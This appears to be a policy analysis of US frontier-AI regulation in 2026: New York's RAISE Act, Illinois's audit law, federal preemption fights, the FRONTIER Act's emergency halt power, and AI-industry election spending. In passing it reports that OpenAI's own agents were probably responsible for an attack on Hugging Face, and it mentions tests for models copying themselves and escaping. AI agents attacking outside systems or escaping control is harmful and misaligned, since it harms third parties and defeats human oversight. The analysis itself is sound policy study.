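The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). In November the state opened a website where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against developers that don't register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how.

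Few companies will have to register. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The Paypers also names Anthropic among the companies that must register, so the public estimates may have missed some models. The office will publish a list of the companies that file.

The main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a summary is due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the one for the first full quarter is due by the end of April. The attorney general, who can sue for penalties, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

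A week earlier Hochul had launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the centre will likely be limited because it can study only what companies disclose publicly. Like Britain's institute, it cannot make companies hand over unreleased models.

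### Audits in Illinois

Illinois approved SB 315 by June 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties resemble those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which fall most heavily on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that evaluators must write a report identifying where a developer has failed to comply. Evaluators who neglect their duties may face penalties, which CSIS warns could discourage the independent researchers who do much of the existing work.

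The result of a compliance audit also depends on what the developer promised. Suppose one company's framework promises ten safety tests and the company runs nine, while another company promises two and runs both. The audit would fault the first company and clear the second, although the first ran more tests. Developers could respond by promising less, but they would have to do so in a public document.

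Even so, auditors could settle questions that outsiders cannot. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, the public had little evidence besides the framework's wording and OpenAI's own account. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked what the company did.

#### What support for two rival bills would reveal

A rival Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability. It would lower a company's costs, while SB 315 would raise them, so a company's position on one bill helps in interpreting its position on the other.

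A developer could gain from an audit requirement combined with a cap on liability, even if it thought the audits were useless. Suppose audits cost the developer $5 million a year, and it faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $2 billion for a disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $20 million a year. If a law capped the payment at $200 million, the expected cost would fall to $2 million. The developer would spend $5 million a year on audits but reduce its expected disaster costs by $18 million, for an expected net gain of $13 million a year.

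Support for both bills would therefore be weak evidence of whether a developer wanted outside scrutiny. It would not prove bad faith either, because a company might sincerely believe that no insurer would cover a catastrophe. A developer that endorsed the audits before the vote and opposed the limit on liability would give stronger evidence that it wanted scrutiny, since it would be accepting an expense and refusing protection. Support for the liability limit alone would suggest that the developer mainly wanted less exposure to lawsuits.

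OpenAI praised the Illinois law only after the state had approved it, so its praise is weak evidence. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, which suggests that Anthropic would rather have Congress set the terms than Illinois, though it could still want audits everywhere. Trade associations are more likely to object to compulsory audits. The Business Software Alliance objected to California's voluntary scheme on the grounds that standards are still developing, and that objection applies more strongly to a legal requirement.

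### The measures that spread

CSIS compared six state bills (including the vetoed SB 1047), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found that all nine documents call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks.

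The state measures that were still alive in mid-2026 agree less on how outsiders should check this work.

| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Protects whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Optional | 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Required | 15 days | Yes |
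| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill in June 2026 | Optional | 15 days | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill in June 2026 | Required | Developer decides | Yes |

California's voluntary scheme for certifying auditors also has counterparts, since Virginia and Connecticut have enacted similar ones.

The nine documents with the same four measures did not arrive at them independently. Hochul copied SB 53, and CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which other bills moved towards the California text after it became law. Many people also worked on several of the documents. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the Code and the California expert report. The same few developers commented on almost all of the documents.

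### Agreement on what works, or on what developers will tolerate

The convergence could mean that experts and officials have found the measures that work. Requiring companies to publish their frameworks is sensible whatever else a state does, because outsiders can't check a promise that a company keeps secret. California's experts also recommended disclosure.

There is little evidence, however, that the four measures prevent serious harm. The laws are new, and CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. SB 53 also left out the outside evaluation that California's experts favoured, which suggests that legislators weren't choosing measures mainly by how well they worked.

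The other explanation is that legislators settled for what the largest developers would tolerate. This fits the removal of the release ban and the power to shut a model down, either of which could have kept a developer from offering a product. The June version of the RAISE Act also required companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance, whereas the final version requires only "internal governance practices". CSIS attributes such cuts largely to industry opposition and to a concern that the duties were too prescriptive.

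SB 53 passed although Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, so "tolerate" cannot mean "approve". But the companies and their allies helped limit what the law required. Neither explanation accounts well for the lack of whistleblower protection in New York's law. CSIS calls such protection effective and cheap, and developers already had to comply with it in California.

Illinois's audit requirement is partial evidence against the second explanation. It gives an outsider access to evidence that a company might prefer to keep private, and similar requirements had failed in California and New York. But developers were also becoming more willing to accept audits. In September, six companies promised outside audits in the White House accord. An audit requirement that became law in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that legislators overruled the industry than the same requirement would have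 been in 2024.

None of the three enacted laws lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous, and that looks like the limit of the settlement so far. CSIS found in June that shutdown powers had lost support. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. By September, Hochul was suggesting that New York could require a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Newsom's report proposed a shutdown power two months later. If a state enacts such a power while the leading developers still oppose it, the second explanation will be much less convincing.

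For now, that explanation accounts for the weak duties better than copying does, though copying explains their similar wording. As in California, acceptance of the safety frame helps explain why the laws exist but not how strong they are, because Hochul acknowledged the danger while weakening the bill.

New York has reached *accepted in institutions*, chiefly because of the Binghamton centre. Its RAISE Act is at *law enacted* and moves to *law in force* on 1 January 2027. Most of the act's duties are codifying, but the incident reports and the summaries on internal use are constraining. Illinois has reached *accepted in words*, because its legislators listed loss of control among the risks but founded no comparable body. SB 315 is also at *law enacted*, and its audits are constraining for any developer that would not otherwise have hired an independent auditor.

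## Congress, federal preemption and election spending

Companies that fought the state laws often said they wanted Congress to pass one national law. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, but it had twice refused to override state AI laws. Members of both parties had also sponsored a bill that would let an official order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, a power that no state has enacted.

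### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check compliance. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

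Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opposed most AI regulation. Altman now said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release, and asked for a single, light federal framework.

The government had changed since 2023, when senators of both parties invited witnesses to propose rules. By 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vance, speaking in Paris, had dismissed talk of AI safety. Competition had also become closer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and a company loses more by waiting for a licence when a rival is close behind. Altman may simply have changed his mind for that reason.

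But OpenAI risked little by proposing the 2023 licensing plan, because no licensing bill was before Congress. The company asked for less when it faced actual legal texts. It had sought lighter duties in the EU's AI Act in 2022, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws through a voluntary federal partnership. These requests are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than either hearing, and they suggest that it had never wanted licensing very much.

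### Overriding the states without replacing them

In May 2025, two weeks after Altman's second appearance, the House made the first serious attempt at preemption by passing a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate as a condition on federal money, because a budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority only if its provisions affect the budget. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved to strike it, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

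Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote suggests. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. By September he was calling the idea "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

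Trump then acted alone. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". The text, the White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no such standard. It gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
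- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and the listed states would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Two other agencies would look for ways to override state laws under their existing powers.
- Trump's advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress, which could not touch child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and officials in both parties pointed this out. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, as saying that "an executive order can't block states". The agencies also moved slowly. In May 2026, according to National Law Review, the Commerce Department's list had still not appeared. The Federal Trade Commission did not ask for comments on a proposed policy statement until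 July.

However, pressure on states can work without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump's order had criticised by name. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a complaint by EPIC, a privacy group, that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only cause of the change, since Colorado's governor had doubts about the law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once.

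The White House (2026) published its plan for Congress on 20 March. It wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and that Congress should not create a new federal body to write AI rules. It asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies understood what frontier models could do and had plans for the dangers, but it proposed no requirements for developers on catastrophic risk. If Congress had adopted the plan, California's SB 53 would probably have lost much of its force, and no federal duties would have replaced it.

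### Three meanings of "one national standard"

Almost everyone in this debate says they want a single national standard, but they may mean very different things by it, as three hypothetical companies illustrate.

| Company | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict federal law | State laws | No rules |
| B | Light federal law | No rules | State laws |
| C | No rules | Light federal law | State laws |

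Each company would rather have its preferred kind of federal law than fifty state laws, so each can honestly sign the same letter. Company A would likely oppose a moratorium that blocks state laws without a federal replacement, while B and C would likely support it. Telling B from C would require seeing how they respond to a light federal law when they face no threat of state laws.

The 2025 moratorium was close to a real-world version of this test. Dario Amodei attacked it in the New York Times as too blunt, which fits company A. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged the Senate to pass it, which fits B or C. The test is imperfect because a company could have supported the moratorium hoping that Congress would pass federal rules later.

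Uniform rules have advantages. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A small company that sells a hiring tool in every state might have to follow many of them. The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association assumed, so the total is a poor measure of what the state laws cost companies.

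The argument is weaker for frontier models. Only three states had enacted broad safety laws for frontier developers, and two of those states had copied much of the third's law. A developer that complied with the strictest version of each duty would have little trouble meeting the other versions.

### The bills

#### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that offered preemption to critics of state AI laws and federal duties to those laws' defenders. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

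The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) took much of its text from California's SB 53, including the thresholds, the requirement to publish a safety framework and the deadline for incident reports. It would go further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued.

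These auditors would also judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors check compliance. Under the draft, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed benefits of $100 billion for a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the model would pass, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Much of that risk would fall on people other than the company and its customers, who would receive most of the benefits. An auditor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, since nobody knows either.

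The bill's timing also favoured developers. States would lose the power to regulate AI development as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Both the duties and the preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, states would lose their power for three years, and the main federal duties would apply for about two.

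Reports conflicted on which state laws the draft would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's SB 315 would survive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported the opposite, citing Trahan's office, which said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal. The draft blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model and spared those about its deployment. A safety framework covers both, so a court might have had to block part of a state law and spare the rest. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

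#### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the package. In July, the House Science Committee approved bills containing most of the less disputed parts, such as research and education. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The FRONTIER Act's main addition was a power for the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would make it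 harder for a president to do informally what the government appeared to do to OpenAI in June.

Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring the government to persuade a judge before it can stop anything. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. An agent can do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare a case, but a secretary who acts first could halt a competitor's product for weeks on a pretext. Neither procedure would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI found out only a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible.

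| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of very large models with AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |
| Audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | By licensed independent organisations | Regular reviews by registered evaluators |
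| Power to halt a model | No emergency power; a court can order a developer to comply | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power; wilful violations are crimes | Not public |
| State laws | None on AI development for three years | As introduced, no new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incidents; in Trahan's rewrite, stricter state laws survive | Overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

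Trahan's rewrite of 19 November, after the elections, changes the clause on state laws to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

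A federal floor would leave California free to set stricter rules, but it would not give companies the uniformity they had asked for. A developer that sincerely wanted one strict rule everywhere could therefore object to it. The companies' reactions to the emergency power will be easier to interpret, because wanting uniformity is no reason to oppose that power.

#### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

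On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules, in a policy statement rather than a bill. In June it had proposed that Congress turn the states' frontier laws into national ones. This position differs greatly from Altman's 2025 testimony, but OpenAI already had to obey SB 53 and would soon have to obey the laws of New York and Illinois. A single federal version of the same duties would add little to its obligations and might make compliance easier. The call is therefore as consistent with strategic accommodation as with a change of heart. OpenAI's request in August for a stricter SB 53 is better evidence of a change.

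### When a developer would want to be bound

Trump doubted that industry leaders could want strict rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Industry leaders might want strict rules because a rule can raise the profits of the companies it binds.

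*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to show how weak regulation can backfire. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a second company, the specialist, adapts it for customers. Safety is a single number, which the developer sets first and the specialist can then raise. In the paper's basic example, the finished product earns revenue equal to its safety level, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. The results below assume that the two companies split the revenue equally.

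| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company stops adding safety when a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. They would both earn more if they both added more. But if the developer went first and raised safety to 0.5, the specialist could add just 0.25 and earn 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this, so it holds back. A law that binds both companies solves the problem because neither can break the agreement. Laufer and colleagues call such a law a commitment device, and suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

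The second row describes a rule that a developer might like for worse reasons. If the law makes only the specialist responsible and requires slightly less safety than the market already provides, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule, and the developer earns more. The White House's March plan came fairly close to this. It would have stopped states from regulating development and from penalising developers for what others do with their models, while general laws still applied to users.

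The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Customers pay more for a safer product.
- The companies know each other's costs, and nobody escapes the rule.
- The developer has no rivals.
- Harm to outsiders does not appear in the companies' profits, or anywhere else in the model.

The last assumption is a serious one for catastrophic risks, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm. The paper also does not describe a race between developers. Its reasoning still applies, though, if two rivals each want to spend more on safety but fear losing customers to the other, which is roughly what Amodei argued in September.

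Under the model, a developer that wants a commitment device needs a rule with real penalties that binds both itself and its rivals, because it gains nothing from a vague duty that others can ignore. Support for the FRONTIER Act's audits and fines would fit that motive much better than support for the March plan.

### What the campaign money shows

A political position is harder to fake through election spending than through testimony. Most of the spending went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

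#### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and raised $125 million that year. Its donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's estimate that Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. The group has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

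Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Its nonprofit urged Congress to adopt the White House's March plan, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. That plan would have removed state rules and put no safety duties on developers, so Leading the Future looks like company B or C.

Most voters would not have learned from the super PAC's advertisements that it wanted lighter AI rules. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the group planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI. It borrowed this method from the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 committee. There were exceptions, such as an early advertisement against Alex Bores that criticized a patchwork of state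 rules. A sponsor that leaves its cause out of its advertisements probably expects voters to dislike that cause. A victory for one of the group's candidates is therefore not evidence that voters wanted lighter rules.

#### Meta

Meta announced $65 million for two committees of its own, with $20 million for one in California and $45 million for one active in other states. Both focused on state elections, as one would expect if Meta's main worry was state law. The spending supports the view that Meta sincerely opposed SB 53, but it cannot show whether Meta wanted a federal law instead.

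#### Public First Action

Public First Action supported candidates who wanted stricter AI oversight. Anthropic promised it $20 million in February 2026, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put its total funding at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. These donations are evidence that Anthropic wants some binding rules, because it could have gained a reputation for safety with less than $40 million, and some of the candidates had written laws that bind it. It may also want rules that suit it better than its competitors.

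#### The Bores race

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first big target. It spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs".

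His supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so money alone doesn't explain his defeat well. The seat was safe for the Democrats, and whichever Democrat won was likely to have similar views on most subjects. The $8 million Leading the Future spent against him therefore makes more sense as a warning to other legislators who might write a bill like his. Hochul had already replaced most of the RAISE Act with California's text, so Leading the Future was objecting to more than the strict original.

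#### Results in November

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First spent $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. The success rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists three Republicans among the losers, including a sitting senator in South Carolina. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

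Support for a candidate also may not show what a donor thinks of the candidate's bills. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future was backing Obernolte in his 2 June primary. Two days after the primary, he published a draft that would have made OpenAI open its records to auditors twice a year. The group may have wanted access to an influential legislator or accepted audits in exchange for preemption.

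Brockman withdrew a further $25 million gift in September, the same month OpenAI called for compulsory rules. The money was his own, and he may have been reacting to bad publicity. But giving it would have made OpenAI's new position very hard to believe.

### The votes a bill would need

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question did not separate AI from data centres, and many people dislike data centres because of their electricity bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. These results give a mandate to act on AI, but not clearly on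 frontier models.

The outgoing Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the start of December, though Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, which plans to write bills and advise colleagues after an incident. Any bill still unfinished when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

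#### Committees

The majority party chairs every committee, and a chair can bring a bill forward or let it die without a vote. In January the Democrats take over the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so Trahan will no longer need a Republican to get her bill a hearing. But AI falls under many committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Even if they all accept that AI is dangerous, a dispute over who writes the bill could delay it by a year.

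#### Sixty votes

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a bill supported by all 56 Democrats would still need four Republican votes. The budget procedure avoids this rule, but it would not suit duties such as audits and incident reports, which have little to do with the budget.

Finding four Republicans should be possible. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune and Cruz were revising an older safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. WLRN relays a report that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. These Republicans might accept binding duties or Trahan's floor, but not both.

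#### The veto

Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 31 House Republicans, or fewer if they win any undecided seats, and 11 Republican senators. Winning that many Republican votes would be very hard for a bill that Trump opposes. He has signed a voluntary accord with the companies and promised never to "stifle" AI, and the FRONTIER Act's new powers conflict with his March plan. Sponsors could attach the safety rules to a bill he needs, such as the defence budget, which is how his allies tried to pass preemption in 2025.

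A bill can therefore fail over its clause on state laws even when both parties accept its premise. Protecting stricter state laws wins over wavering Democrats but removes the main thing that Republicans and the industry wanted in return. Trahan's rewrite probably improves the bill's chances in the House and reduces them in the Senate and at the White House.

Deadlock in Congress no longer favours the AI industry as it did in 2023. If Congress does nothing, California's law stays in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January. AI developers that want to escape state laws now need Congress to act, so in 2026 they may seek a federal law, and they have a reason to accept federal duties they would once have fought. Their position differs from that of American employers in 1935, who faced a federal law they could not escape by moving between states.

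Congress is at *accepted in words* on the acceptance scale. Members of both parties have written bills that define catastrophic risk, but the new caucus has no budget or legal powers of its own. Congress is at *bill proposed* on the binding scale. The FRONTIER Act's safety-plan provisions would codify existing practice, but its emergency power would constrain every developer it covers.
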